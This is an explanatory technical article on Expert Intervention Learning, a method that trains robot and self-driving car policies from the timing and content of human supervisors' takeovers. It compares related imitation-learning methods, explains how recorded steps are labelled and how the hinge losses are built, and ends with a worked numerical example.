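# Expert Intervention Learning: human takeovers as constraints on a learned policy

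## Background: learning from a supervisor who can take over

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) trains a robot or a self-driving vehicle from the moments when a human supervisor takes control of it. It is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a person's behaviour rather than from a programmed measure of success. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented the method in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. Their journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), added proofs, a counterexample to a competing method and an experiment with an inconsistent supervisor.

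Both papers start with the example of a rally car that steers itself around a track while an expert driver watches and gives no input. When the car starts to skid off the track, the driver takes over, recovers the car and hands control back.

The car can learn to recover by copying what the driver has just demonstrated. It can also learn from the moments before the takeover, when it was doing something bad enough to make the driver act. For a long stretch before that, the driver watched the car and left it alone, so that driving was presumably fine. A car that learns only from the recovery gets good at escaping skids, but the driver would rather it stayed near the middle of the track and didn't skid.

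The person watching is the *supervisor* and the agent in training is the *learner*. In a *takeover*, or intervention, the supervisor takes control, and the *correction* is what the supervisor then does until handing control back. The correction gives *explicit feedback* by showing which action the supervisor chose in a given state. The timing of the takeover gives *implicit feedback* that the behaviour just before it was unacceptable and that the behaviour the supervisor left alone was acceptable.

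A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment (for the car, its position, heading and speed), an *action* $a$ is what the agent does there, and a *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state. A decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states and a number of steps $T$. It usually also includes a reward, a number for each step that the agent tries to maximise. Spencer and colleagues leave the reward unspecified, so the learner has only the supervisor's behaviour to learn from. The symbol $d_\pi$ denotes the distribution of states that the agent visits when policy $\pi$ is in control, averaged over the run, so it changes with the policy.

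### Copying, and the states nobody demonstrated

The simplest way to learn from a person is behaviour cloning. The person performs the task, a computer records pairs of states and actions, and a standard supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Demonstrating takes time, and for a rally car it can take many hours of driving to cover the conditions the car might meet. But the person only has to drive, which experts do well.

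Cloning an expert's behavior can fail because the training data come from the states the *expert* visits. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, had this problem when teaching a small drone to fly through a forest. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of the recorded flight was straight, with trees off to the side. The cloned policy was slightly worse than the pilots and eventually flew the drone directly toward a tree, closer than any pilot had come. It needed to turn hard to avoid the tree, but the data contained no examples of this.

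*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the loss from a cloned policy's errors. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, its extra loss over a run of $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. Roughly, the first error can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and the learner may then keep making errors for up to $T$ more. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which means an error at every step. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the average would be one.

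Spencer and colleagues cite this quadratic growth as a reason to involve a person during training, but later work has somewhat weakened that argument. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning can achieve linear growth if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. Their result for deterministic experts requires the learner's class of policies to contain the expert's. Under those conditions, they also proved that interactive methods cannot do better in general when the amount of data is measured in whole demonstrations.

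That guarantee depends on matching the expert's action exactly with high probability, so it is less reassuring for steering, where a learned angle is only ever close to the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert accumulates error that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the system itself damps disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that sample actions from a diffusion model, did better in their simulations.

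In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) measured annotation effort per labelled state instead of per demonstration. They proved that, by this measure, an interactive method beats cloning if the expert can recover easily from mistakes and an interactive label does not take much more effort than a step of ordinary demonstration. On several simulated locomotion tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half the labels. This seems a sounder reason for interaction than the old quadratic bound, and it raises the practical question of how much effort a label takes from the person who gives it.

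### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects expert labels for the states the learner visits. The first policy comes from ordinary cloning. The learner then runs that policy, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. These pairs join the existing data, a new policy trains on the combined set, and the cycle repeats. By the later rounds, the data include states that the learner's own mistakes produce, along with the actions the expert would take to recover. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

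This is an odd job for a human expert. The drone pilot moved a joystick while the learner flew, and the computer recorded the pilot's commands without executing them. Pilots who could not feel the effect of a command tended to turn too far. They also had to react to whatever the drone did next, which added delay. Ross and colleagues eventually drew a line on the video to show where the pilot's command would have sent the drone, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared such labelling with demonstration in a small preliminary study. Ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by demonstrating the task and once by labelling the robot's own attempts. With 60 runs of training data, the policies trained on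 demonstrations succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the DAgger-style ones 40 per cent, even though DAgger has the better theoretical guarantee.

DAgger can also mix control by making a weighted random choice at each step between executing the expert's action and the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected that this feels to a human like lag in the controls, and that people respond by overcorrecting. In their Human-Gated DAgger, the learner keeps control until the person judges that it has left a "permitted set" of safe states. The person then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the actions from these recoveries enter the training data.

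Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around, both in simulation and on a real car with simulated obstacles. Training began with behavior cloning on 10,000 labels, then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, though fewer in the last because the learner seldom needed the human to take over by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than either DAgger or cloning. The person doesn't have to label every state but must watch constantly and react quickly, so Kelly and colleagues rule out the method for domains where people can't do this.

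The procedure is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a large pretrained model for robots that fold deformable objects. Its training includes a stage of this kind, which records labels only while the human is in control. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy-IIL*, likewise give the learner's own steps a training weight of zero. They distinguish the burden of operating a robot from the burden of monitoring it, and warn that fatigue can degrade the data. Takeovers spare the supervisor much of the work of operating the robot, but the supervisor must still monitor it, and HG-DAgger gets no training data from that monitoring.

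HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers only to estimate where the finished policy is risky. At each takeover it logs the learner's "doubt", a measure of how much several neural networks differ in the action they output, and it averages the last quarter of these entries to set a risk threshold. This threshold isn't used to train the policy, and neither is the driving that the supervisor watched and accepted.

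### When silence is feedback

Researchers studied what a learner can infer from a trainer's silence before EIL. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had users teach an on-screen dog to chase rats. After each action, the user could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Many real dog trainers give treats generously and hardly ever punish, so a missing treat suggests that the dog did something wrong. Silence would suggest that the dog got it right if the trainer only punished.

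Loftin and colleagues put this into a probability model. Let $\mu^+$ be the chance that a trainer stays silent after judging an action correct, $\mu^-$ the chance of silence after judging it incorrect, and $\epsilon$ (here a different quantity from the cloning error above) the chance of misjudging the action. Then

$$p(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-, \qquad p(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-.$$

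For a trainer who mostly rewards, with $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and the misjudgement rate of 0.085 estimated from the volunteers, silence is about five times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Swapping the two $\mu$ values reverses the inference. If they are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

So a learner has to know which kind of trainer it has. In 227 training sessions with volunteers, trainers mostly gave rewards in 125, used reward and punishment about equally freely in 93, mostly punished in 6 and gave little feedback in 3. The volunteers included members of dog-training communities, which probably inflated the number of mostly-reward sessions; the balanced style was much more common among paid online workers. An algorithm that inferred each trainer's style during training needed significantly fewer steps to learn the whole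 task than a version that ignored silence. It was not clearly faster at reaching 50 or 75 per cent correct, presumably because it first needs enough explicit feedback to work out what the trainer's silence means.

### The three assumptions of EIL

Spencer and colleagues do not infer the supervisor's style. They fix it in advance, with an interaction model in three parts:

1. The supervisor has a fixed set $G$ of state-action pairs that are good enough. This is the *acceptable region*.
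2. While the learner stays inside $G$, the supervisor does nothing, even if the learner's actions differ from those the supervisor would have chosen.
3. As soon as the learner leaves $G$, the supervisor takes over and steers back into it.

A supervisor who gives feedback only by taking over is, in Loftin's terms, a trainer who only punishes. Such trainers appeared in 6 of 227 dog-training sessions, but that mismatch alone would not worry me if the learner were a car instead of a dog.

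Reading silence as approval is more plausible on a race track than in a dog-training game, because a supervisor in a moving car cannot give rewards and letting a bad action pass may cause a crash. It is still an assumption, and it will fail if the supervisor is slow or nervous.

The acceptable region $G$ differs slightly from the permitted set in HG-DAgger. Kelly and colleagues define the permitted set over states alone, whereas $G$ contains state-action pairs, so the same spot near the edge of the track can be acceptable with the wheels turned inward and unacceptable with them turned outward.

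Given these assumptions, the learner's main goal is to avoid takeovers:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{(s, \pi(s)) \notin G\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the average share of time the learner spends outside the acceptable region. Spencer and colleagues treat a takeover as the end of the learner's run, so this average excludes the states the supervisor steers through. A second term, with an adjustable weight, counts the learner's disagreements with the supervisor's actions during corrections. Training replaces both counts with hinge losses.

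EIL's main goal, avoiding takeovers, is weaker than matching the expert everywhere. Suppose the supervisor would take a bend half a metre further to the left than the learner does. Behaviour cloning treats the difference as an error, but under EIL's main goal it is an error only if it would make the supervisor take over. A perfect copy of the supervisor would meet this goal, assuming the supervisor finds their own driving acceptable, but so would many other policies, and the learner needs to find only one. The learner also needs less information. To match the expert everywhere, it would have to know the expert's action in every state, which is why DAgger asks for so many labels. To avoid takeovers, it needs to know only roughly where the boundary of $G$ runs, and a supervisor who watches and occasionally steps in provides evidence about that boundary all the time.

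The drawback is that the main goal does not reward further improvement once the learner is inside $G$. A smooth driver and a clumsy one score the same if the supervisor tolerates both. A car that does not move also scores the same if the supervisor tolerates it, so a supervisor who wants the car to complete laps has to treat lack of progress as a reason to take over.

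## Labelling the steps of a recorded run

EIL trains on recorded runs, and every step needs a label before training. Spencer and colleagues label each step as acceptable, unacceptable or correction, with two settings determining which label applies.

EIL labels the last part of the learner's driving before a takeover unacceptable and everything earlier acceptable. The setting $\alpha_L$ is the share of the learner's steps labelled unacceptable.

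EIL labels every step of the supervisor's driving as a correction, which means that the supervisor's action was better than the alternatives in that state. It also labels the first part of the correction unacceptable, because a takeover doesn't immediately fix the problem. For example, a car that is sliding when the supervisor takes the wheel will slide a little longer. The setting $\alpha_E$ is the share of the correction that gets both labels.

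So a step can be both a correction and unacceptable. For example, countersteering is the right response to a skid, but the car should not have been skidding in the first place. With both labels, the car can learn to countersteer when it skids and to avoid skidding. Spencer and colleagues set $\alpha_E$ to zero in their driving experiments because a skilled driver recovered quickly. They suggest a positive value when the first moments of a correction are jerky and the learner should avoid the states in which they occur.

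### One run, three windows

In one example run, the learner drives for 50 steps and the supervisor then drives for 12. If the last 15 learner steps are blamed for the takeover, steps 1 to 35 are acceptable, steps 36 to 50 are unacceptable, and steps 51 to 62 are corrections, so $\alpha_L = 15/50 = 0.3$ and $\alpha_E = 0$. If the car kept sliding for the first three steps of the correction, $\alpha_E$ should be $3/12 = 0.25$. Steps 51 to 53 would then have two labels each, giving 65 labels for 62 steps.

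The correct labels depend on when the driving went wrong, which the recording doesn't show. Suppose the car entered a bend too fast at step 36 and everything before that was fine. Of the three windows below, only the 15-step window then gets every label right.

| Window | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Corrections | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 45 | 5 | 12 | 10 (steps 36–45: bad driving labelled acceptable) |
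| 15 steps | 35 | 15 | 12 | none |
| 30 steps | 20 | 30 | 12 | 15 (steps 21–35: good driving labelled unacceptable) |

The short window makes the worse error, at least in this example. It labels the fast entry into the bend as driving that the supervisor approved, and it will do so in every run that ends the same way, so collecting more runs doesn't help. The long window labels ordinary driving on the straight before the bend as unacceptable. In other runs the car may drive along the same straight without a takeover, and the acceptable labels from those runs offset the wrong ones. This doesn't happen where a takeover always follows, such as on the approach to a corner that the learner can't yet take. There a long window can teach the car to avoid a stretch of road it has to use.

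Spencer and colleagues define $\alpha_L$ as a fraction of the run but choose it by counting steps, which is easy to get wrong in code. Fifteen steps are 30 per cent of a 50-step run, 21 per cent of a 70-step run and 75 per cent of a 20-step run. If someone fixes $\alpha_L$ at 0.3 instead, the 20-step run gets a window of 6 steps and the 70-step run a window of 21. Neither the driver's reactions nor the car's momentum depends on how long the car had been driving before it got into trouble, so it makes more sense to fix the number of steps and recompute the fraction each time. For a run with $n$ learner steps,

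$$\alpha_L = \min(1,\; 15/n).$$

A learner that lasts only 12 steps gets no acceptable labels at all.

### Why fifteen steps

EIL assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the learner leaves the acceptable region. Taken literally, this means that only the last step before the takeover was outside the region, which doesn't justify using a window of several steps.

Spencer and colleagues blamed 15 steps because of how the test car chose its actions. It was a one-tenth-scale racing car with a library of 64 short motion plans, each reaching 15 steps, or about 3 metres, ahead. At every step the car picked the plan with the lowest cost, carried out only its first control, and compared all 64 plans again. An "action" was therefore a whole plan. By the time the car reached a bad state, that state had typically been within its planning range for 15 steps, and the car had kept choosing plans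 that led there. The supervisor could see only the resulting motion. Spencer and colleagues note that this look-ahead was usually much longer than the supervisor's reaction time, so they used its length as the window.

The corrections needed some processing for the same reason. A person steers freely and doesn't choose from a library of plans. For each correction step, Spencer and colleagues found the plan whose path was closest to the one the person then drove, and recorded it as the person's action.

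*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a more general reason for looking further back than the last step. An action, such as entering the bend too fast, may draw no takeover and still lead to states in which a takeover is unavoidable. The absence of a takeover therefore does not quite show that an action was acceptable.

Their own method penalizes only the last step of each run, when the supervisor presses an emergency stop, instead of using a window. That step gets a penalty of $-1$, and all the others get 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then estimates the value of each step from its own penalty and the discounted value of what comes next. Over many updates, the penalty spreads backwards to the steps that made the stop likely and fades where other runs got through safely. This is a more principled way to attribute the stop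 to earlier steps, but it takes enough data to tell which steps led to the stop, whereas a window produces labels from a single run.

Many robots have no explicit planner, so they have no look-ahead from which to set the window. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) also used 15 steps, for a robot arm, but based the number on reaction time, so the match with EIL is a coincidence. The operator took about 2 seconds to respond to a mistake, and the arm performed roughly 15 actions in that time. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, 15 steps would cover only 0.3 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to notice anything. Action preference optimization, a later method for large pretrained robot policies, likewise marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover.

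### When the supervisor reacts late

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) models a takeover at step $t$ as a delayed response to what the car did at step $t-k^*$, where $k^*$ is unknown. In the paper's seven-frame example from a driving simulator, the car is already out of its lane in the first frame, but the supervisor doesn't act until the fourth.

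One of their remedies, Backtracking, rewrites the recorded actions. It keeps the last $M$ steps in memory and assumes that the action $M$ steps before the takeover was still good. It then replaces the actions between that one and the takeover with a gradual transition to the supervisor's first action. Suppose the wheels pointed straight ahead four steps before the takeover and the supervisor then steered 20 degrees to the left. A linear transition would put 5, 10 and 15 degrees in the three steps between. EIL would only mark those steps as unacceptable, whereas Backtracking turns them into examples of better actions.

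Someone still has to choose $M$. The method also works only if an action halfway between two others makes sense. For steering within a lane, it usually does. But if the car was about to pass to the left of an obstacle and the supervisor swerved to the right of it, the halfway action would steer the car into the obstacle.

Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two parts. One predicts where the car should be $k$ steps from now, and the other chooses an action to get there. A late takeover spoils the actions recorded just before it, but $k$ steps later the car is probably back on its path, so the recorded destination is still a good target. A larger $k$ makes this recovery more likely but also makes the action needed to reach the target harder to learn, so they had to find a compromise by experiment.

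Besides needing time to react, a supervisor may be distracted, or may see a small mistake and wait to find out whether the car can fix it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied such delays on simulated roads with human supervisors. They introduced some of the delay deliberately, asking the supervisor to tolerate larger errors as the learner improved, to imitate someone who is starting to trust the car. They also saw unplanned delays, including takeovers too late to prevent a crash.

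The researchers tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling all 30 steps unacceptable worked poorly, and so did labelling every step outside the blamed window acceptable. They concluded that the 30 steps contained both good and bad driving. In the end, they labelled steps acceptable only if they fell outside the 30-step window, which left some of the steps inside it unlabelled.

Even then, every EIL run on the simulated highway ended in a crash or with the car off the road, after an average distance of 130 units. HG-DAgger, which ignores the learner's own steps, averaged 510 units and crashed or left the road in 85 per cent of runs. These results are hard to reconcile with Spencer and colleagues' claim that badly chosen settings smoothly degrade EIL's performance until it is similar to HG-DAgger's. Zhu and colleagues blame the acceptable labels, because late takeovers leave a lot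 of dangerous driving labelled acceptable. The car trained with EIL was the fastest of those they compared.

EIL compared better with HG-DAgger on the other two roads. At a roundabout, both methods completed the task in 61 per cent of runs, and EIL crashed or left the road somewhat less often. At an intersection, EIL completed the task slightly less often than HG-DAgger. But in a simulated walking task, where a program acted as the supervisor, EIL again did much worse, with an average reward of 2,433 against 3,344. So a policy trained with wrong implicit labels can perform worse than one trained without implicit labels.

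Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), doesn't label single steps in the window. After a takeover, or after all the runs are over, the supervisor reports how late it was on a scale with four levels:

- Level 1: the car had made a minor mistake.
- Level 2: it had made a serious mistake, for instance one that would cause a crash within 10 steps.
- Level 3: it would crash unless someone acted immediately.
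- Level 4: it had already crashed, or the takeover couldn't save it.

LfDI then compares 30-step stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. Training fits a cost for each step so that the totals follow this order. Ordinary driving also occurs in stretches without a takeover, so the fit tends to put the extra cost on the kinds of steps that occur mainly in stretches that ended in one.

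On the highway, LfDI covered 928 units and crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's reports with the tolerance levels they had asked for in advance, those figures worsened to 706 units and 58 per cent. A person's rough judgement in hindsight was therefore worth collecting. But the comparisons were not enough by themselves. Without an extra loss that ties the cost to the supervisor's actions, 99 per cent of runs ended in a crash or off the road.

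Better labels can't fix all the damage from a late takeover. In the walking task, Zhu and colleagues also trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of corrections that differed in delay. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. HG-DAgger doesn't use implicit labels, so the drop must come from the corrections themselves. For example, a supervisor who always takes over after a skid has begun never shows the learner how to enter the bend at the right speed.

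### Runs without a takeover, and runs that stop at one

If the supervisor watches a whole run and never takes over, every step is acceptable, so a 60-step run gives 60 acceptable labels. Code that applies a fixed $\alpha_L$ to every run will wrongly label the end of such a run unacceptable.

The labels on the final steps may still be wrong. Spencer and colleagues recorded short runs of 50 to 70 steps, and a recording can stop while the car is drifting towards a wall. If the supervisor would have taken over five steps later, the last ten recorded steps would have fallen within a 15-step window and been labelled as bad. It is safer to leave the last 15 steps of such a run unlabelled, unless the run ended because the car finished the task.

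The absence of an intervention also means nothing if nobody was watching. Zhu and colleagues still used unsupervised runs, automatically assigning level 4 on their scale to those that ended in a crash or off the road. Without these runs, the distance on the highway fell from 928 to 833 units and the share of runs that ended badly rose from 34 to 50 per cent.

Some runs stop at the takeover, for example when the supervisor has only an emergency stop. The 50-step example then has 35 acceptable steps, 15 unacceptable ones and no corrections. EIL can train on these labels alone, although the learner gets no example of what it should have done.

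The opposite case is a supervisor who hands back control and soon takes over again. Each stretch of learner driving counts as a new run, and its window can't extend back past the handover, because the steps before it are the supervisor's own driving. If the second takeover comes after 8 steps, all 8 are labelled unacceptable, and the supervisor may have handed back control too early.

### Labels as weights on the training data

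Two methods from the same period as EIL used the timing of takeovers more simply, to set each step's weight in behaviour cloning.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). Operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and took control by moving a smartphone. The tasks had narrow bottlenecks, such as pushing a rod through a ring, where a small error meant failure. Operators tended to take over just before a bottleneck and hand back control after it, so Mandlekar and colleagues wanted the steps under human control to count for more in training.

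IWR keeps the human's steps and the robot's steps in separate sets, $D_I$ and $D_R$, and draws equal numbers from each during training. This is the same as giving each human step a weight of $|D_R|/|D_I|$ and each robot step a weight of 1. In the example run, each human step would count $50/12 \approx 4.2$ times as much as a robot step.

IWR has no unacceptable label, so it also trains the policy to copy the 15 steps that led to the takeover. Mandlekar and colleagues kept the robot's own steps because a policy trained without them can change a great deal between rounds and then make new mistakes that nobody has recorded a correction for.

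In the rod task, with one operator, IWR succeeded in 87 per cent of trials after three rounds. HG-DAgger and IWR without the equal sampling both reached 75 per cent, and a policy trained on full demonstrations with the same number of human steps reached 77 per cent. In a coffee machine task with three operators, IWR succeeded in 88 per cent of trials, HG-DAgger in 70 per cent and a policy trained on full demonstrations in 65 per cent. IWR kept nearly all of its lead when it trained on data that operators had collected with HG-DAgger, so the weighting accounts for most of the gain.

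Liu and colleagues took the next step with a system called Sirius, which gives the steps before a takeover a class of their own. Its four classes are demonstrations, robot steps, pre-takeover steps and corrections. If class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the recorded data and should make up a share $P^*(c)$ of the training data, each step in it gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

In Sirius, corrections make up half of the training data and pre-takeover steps none of it. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest. The table compares Sirius with IWR on the 62-step example with 38 demonstration steps added, for 100 steps in all. It shows the percentage of the training data that each class would supply. The IWR figures follow the description by Liu and colleagues, which puts demonstrations and robot steps in a single class.

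| Class | Recorded | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 38 | 76 | 21.6 | 38 |
| Robot steps left alone | 35 | 0 | 19.9 | 12 |
| Pre-takeover steps | 15 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Corrections | 12 | 24 | 50 | 50 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They reported success rates 8 per cent higher than those of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots. The real-robot figure comes from one training run per method and 32 trials. A single operator supervised each task.

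Expert Intervention Learning tests its special treatment of each class of step by removing one treatment at a time, using data from the first round of the simulated tasks. Performance fell when pre-takeover steps were treated as ordinary robot steps, so the timing of a takeover does help to separate good robot data from bad, even with a crude 15-step window. Performance also fell without the extra weight on corrections, and without the protected share of demonstrations.

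A weight of zero removes the bad steps from the training data but doesn't push the policy away from them, as EIL's unacceptable label should. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising these steps, using an existing reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of $-0.25$ for each pre-takeover step and $+0.25$ for each correction step. It did clearly worse than Sirius on the same data. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning values from data in which every run eventually succeeds, because the human rescues the ones that would fail. EIL doesn't estimate future reward, so the result is only weak evidence against its approach, but dropping the steps is a serious alternative to penalising them.

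Liu and colleagues also limited the system's memory to 500 runs and compared ways of choosing which to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers first worked best, and it did at least as well as keeping every run. Once a policy that learns by copying has enough uneventful driving, more of it seems to add little.

### Signs of a bad window, and how to check

If the window is too short, the learner gets better at recovering, but the supervisor keeps having to take over in the same places because the training data still contain approved examples of the approach to each failure. If the window is too long, the learner becomes too cautious. It may slow down or stop before a difficult stretch, and the supervisor may then take over because the car is making no progress. Zhu and colleagues warn that high costs make a policy overly conservative.

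The expert's first few actions after a takeover can also help set the length of the window. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these actions to adjust when a robot that decides for itself when to call an expert asks for help. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the call came too late. If the robot's policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the call came too early. Frequent reversals therefore suggest that the errors began well before the takeovers and that the window should be longer, while frequent agreement suggests that much of the driving inside the window was fine.

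A more direct check uses whole runs held out of the training data, because splitting the data by single steps would put almost identical moments in both the training and held-out sets. The supervisor can replay the held-out runs that contain a takeover, slowly if necessary, and mark the step at which the driving first went wrong. The number of steps from that mark to the takeover is the window the run needed. If most runs needed between 12 and 18 steps, a 15-step window is fine. If the numbers range from 3 to 40, no fixed window will work well, and the supervisor's reports of delay become worth the effort.

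It then helps to train with several windows and, for each, plot the learned score on the held-out runs against the number of steps left before the takeover. With a good window, the score should rise above the threshold $B$ near the supervisor's mark and stay below $B$ in runs the supervisor left alone.

Label accuracy is a poor way to choose between windows, because each window produces its own labels. With a one-step window, a score that rates every learner step acceptable matches the labels on 49 of the 50 learner steps in the example, but it is useless because it never identifies a bad step. A fairer test is to count takeovers in new runs, with the same supervisor applying the same standard.

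## Writing the labels as constraints and hinge losses

The labels describe steps that have already happened. To drive, the car needs a rule that also covers states it has never seen, and EIL gets one by learning a *score function* $Q_\theta(s,a)$, which assigns a cost to every action in every state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. The learner always takes the action with the lowest cost:

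$$\pi_\theta(s) = \arg\min_a Q_\theta(s,a).$$

The letter $Q$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it normally stands for the total reward that follows an action. In EIL it is a cost, and a conference reviewer asked Spencer and colleagues to make that clear. EIL's $Q$ also doesn't predict anything. Reinforcement learning requires the value of an action to equal the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, which is called Bellman consistency. EIL drops this requirement, so the labels can shape the score directly.

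On the test car, Spencer and colleagues used a weighted sum of five features. Four are averaged over a motion plan's predicted states: whether the car is out of bounds, how sharply its path curves, how far it is from the nearest obstacle, and how far it is from a reference path. The fifth is a constant. Training had to find only five weights, which probably helps explain why about a minute of human driving was enough.

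### Three constraints

Each kind of label becomes a constraint on the score. A threshold $B$ separates acceptable pairs from unacceptable ones.

1. An acceptable pair costs at most $B$: $\;Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$.
2. An unacceptable pair costs more than $B$: $\;Q_\theta(s,a) > B$.
3. In a correction step, the supervisor's action $a$ costs less than every alternative: $\;Q_\theta(s,a) < Q_\theta(s,a')$ for all $a' \neq a$.

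The third constraint compares actions within one state and does not involve $B$, so an action can have the lowest cost in that state and still exceed $B$. During a skid, for example, countersteering should have the lowest cost, but the cost of every action should exceed $B$.

The third constraint also assumes that the supervisor always does the same thing in the same state. Another conference reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' EIL paper gave the example of an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Each side then has to score better than the other, which is impossible. The damage may be limited, because in both cases swerving also has to score better than driving straight on, and that constraint can be satisfied. By contrast, a policy that outputs a single steering angle and trains on squared error would average the two swerves and hit the obstacle.

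### From counting violations to hinge losses

The obvious goal is to violate as few constraints as possible. If $D_{\text{ok}}$, $D_{\text{bad}}$ and $D_{\text{cor}}$ are the sets of steps labelled acceptable, unacceptable and correction, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{D_{\text{ok}}} \mathbf{1}\{Q_\theta(s,a) > B\} + \sum_{D_{\text{bad}}} \mathbf{1}\{Q_\theta(s,a) \le B\} + \lambda \sum_{D_{\text{cor}}} \sum_{a' \neq a} \mathbf{1}\{Q_\theta(s,a) \ge Q_\theta(s,a')\}.$$

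The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the corrections count. One correction step can add several violations, one for each other plan whose cost is no higher than that of the supervisor's plan.

A count is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count exactly where it was, so the optimiser cannot tell which direction is better. Spencer and colleagues therefore replace each count with a hinge loss, which is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

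$$\ell_{\text{ok}} = \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - B), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\, B - Q_\theta(s,a)),$$

$$\ell_{\text{cor}} = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a')).$$

The first two form the *bounds loss*, which carries the implicit feedback. The third is the *imitation loss*. Training minimises the bounds loss plus $\lambda$ times the imitation loss. Without the bounds loss, EIL becomes a version of HG-DAgger. With $\lambda$ near zero, it learns only from the timing of the interventions, not from what the supervisor did. Spencer and colleagues note that either extreme discards half the feedback and slows learning. They used $\lambda = 1$.

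That value of $\lambda$ favors the corrections, because the imitation loss adds up a hinge for every alternative plan. With 64 plans, the 62-step example run has 50 hinges for the learner's steps and $12 \times 63 = 756$ for the corrections. Averaging over steps, as Spencer and colleagues do in their final objective, still leaves up to 63 hinges in each correction step. Many of these will be zero, since most plans are clearly worse than the supervisor's. But anyone who uses a much larger library of plans should lower $\lambda$ or divide the imitation loss by the number of alternatives. If the actions are continuous, the program can't list every alternative and has to sample some.

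### A worked example

Suppose the score uses three features: how close the plan comes to a wall, how sharply it curves, and a constant 1 whose weight shifts all scores equally. Let $B = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose only two plans are available at the takeover.

| Step | Wall proximity | Curvature | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable pair | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unacceptable pair | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
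| Takeover: human's action | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Takeover: learner's action | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

The human turned sharply away from the wall, while the learner would have carried on almost straight.

With the weights $(0, 1, 0)$, the cost of a plan is its curvature, so the car would avoid turning and drive into the wall. The acceptable pair has a cost of 0.1, which is 0.1 above the threshold. The unacceptable pair has a cost of 0.3, which is above the threshold as required. The human's action should have a lower cost than the learner's, but its cost is 0.6 and the learner's is 0.1, which adds a loss of 0.5. The total loss is $0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6$.

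With the weights $(2, 0, -1)$, the cost is 1 less than twice the wall proximity. The acceptable pair has a cost of $-0.6$ and the unacceptable pair has a cost of 0.8. The human's action has a cost of 0 and the learner's has a cost of 0.6. All the constraints hold, so the loss is 0.

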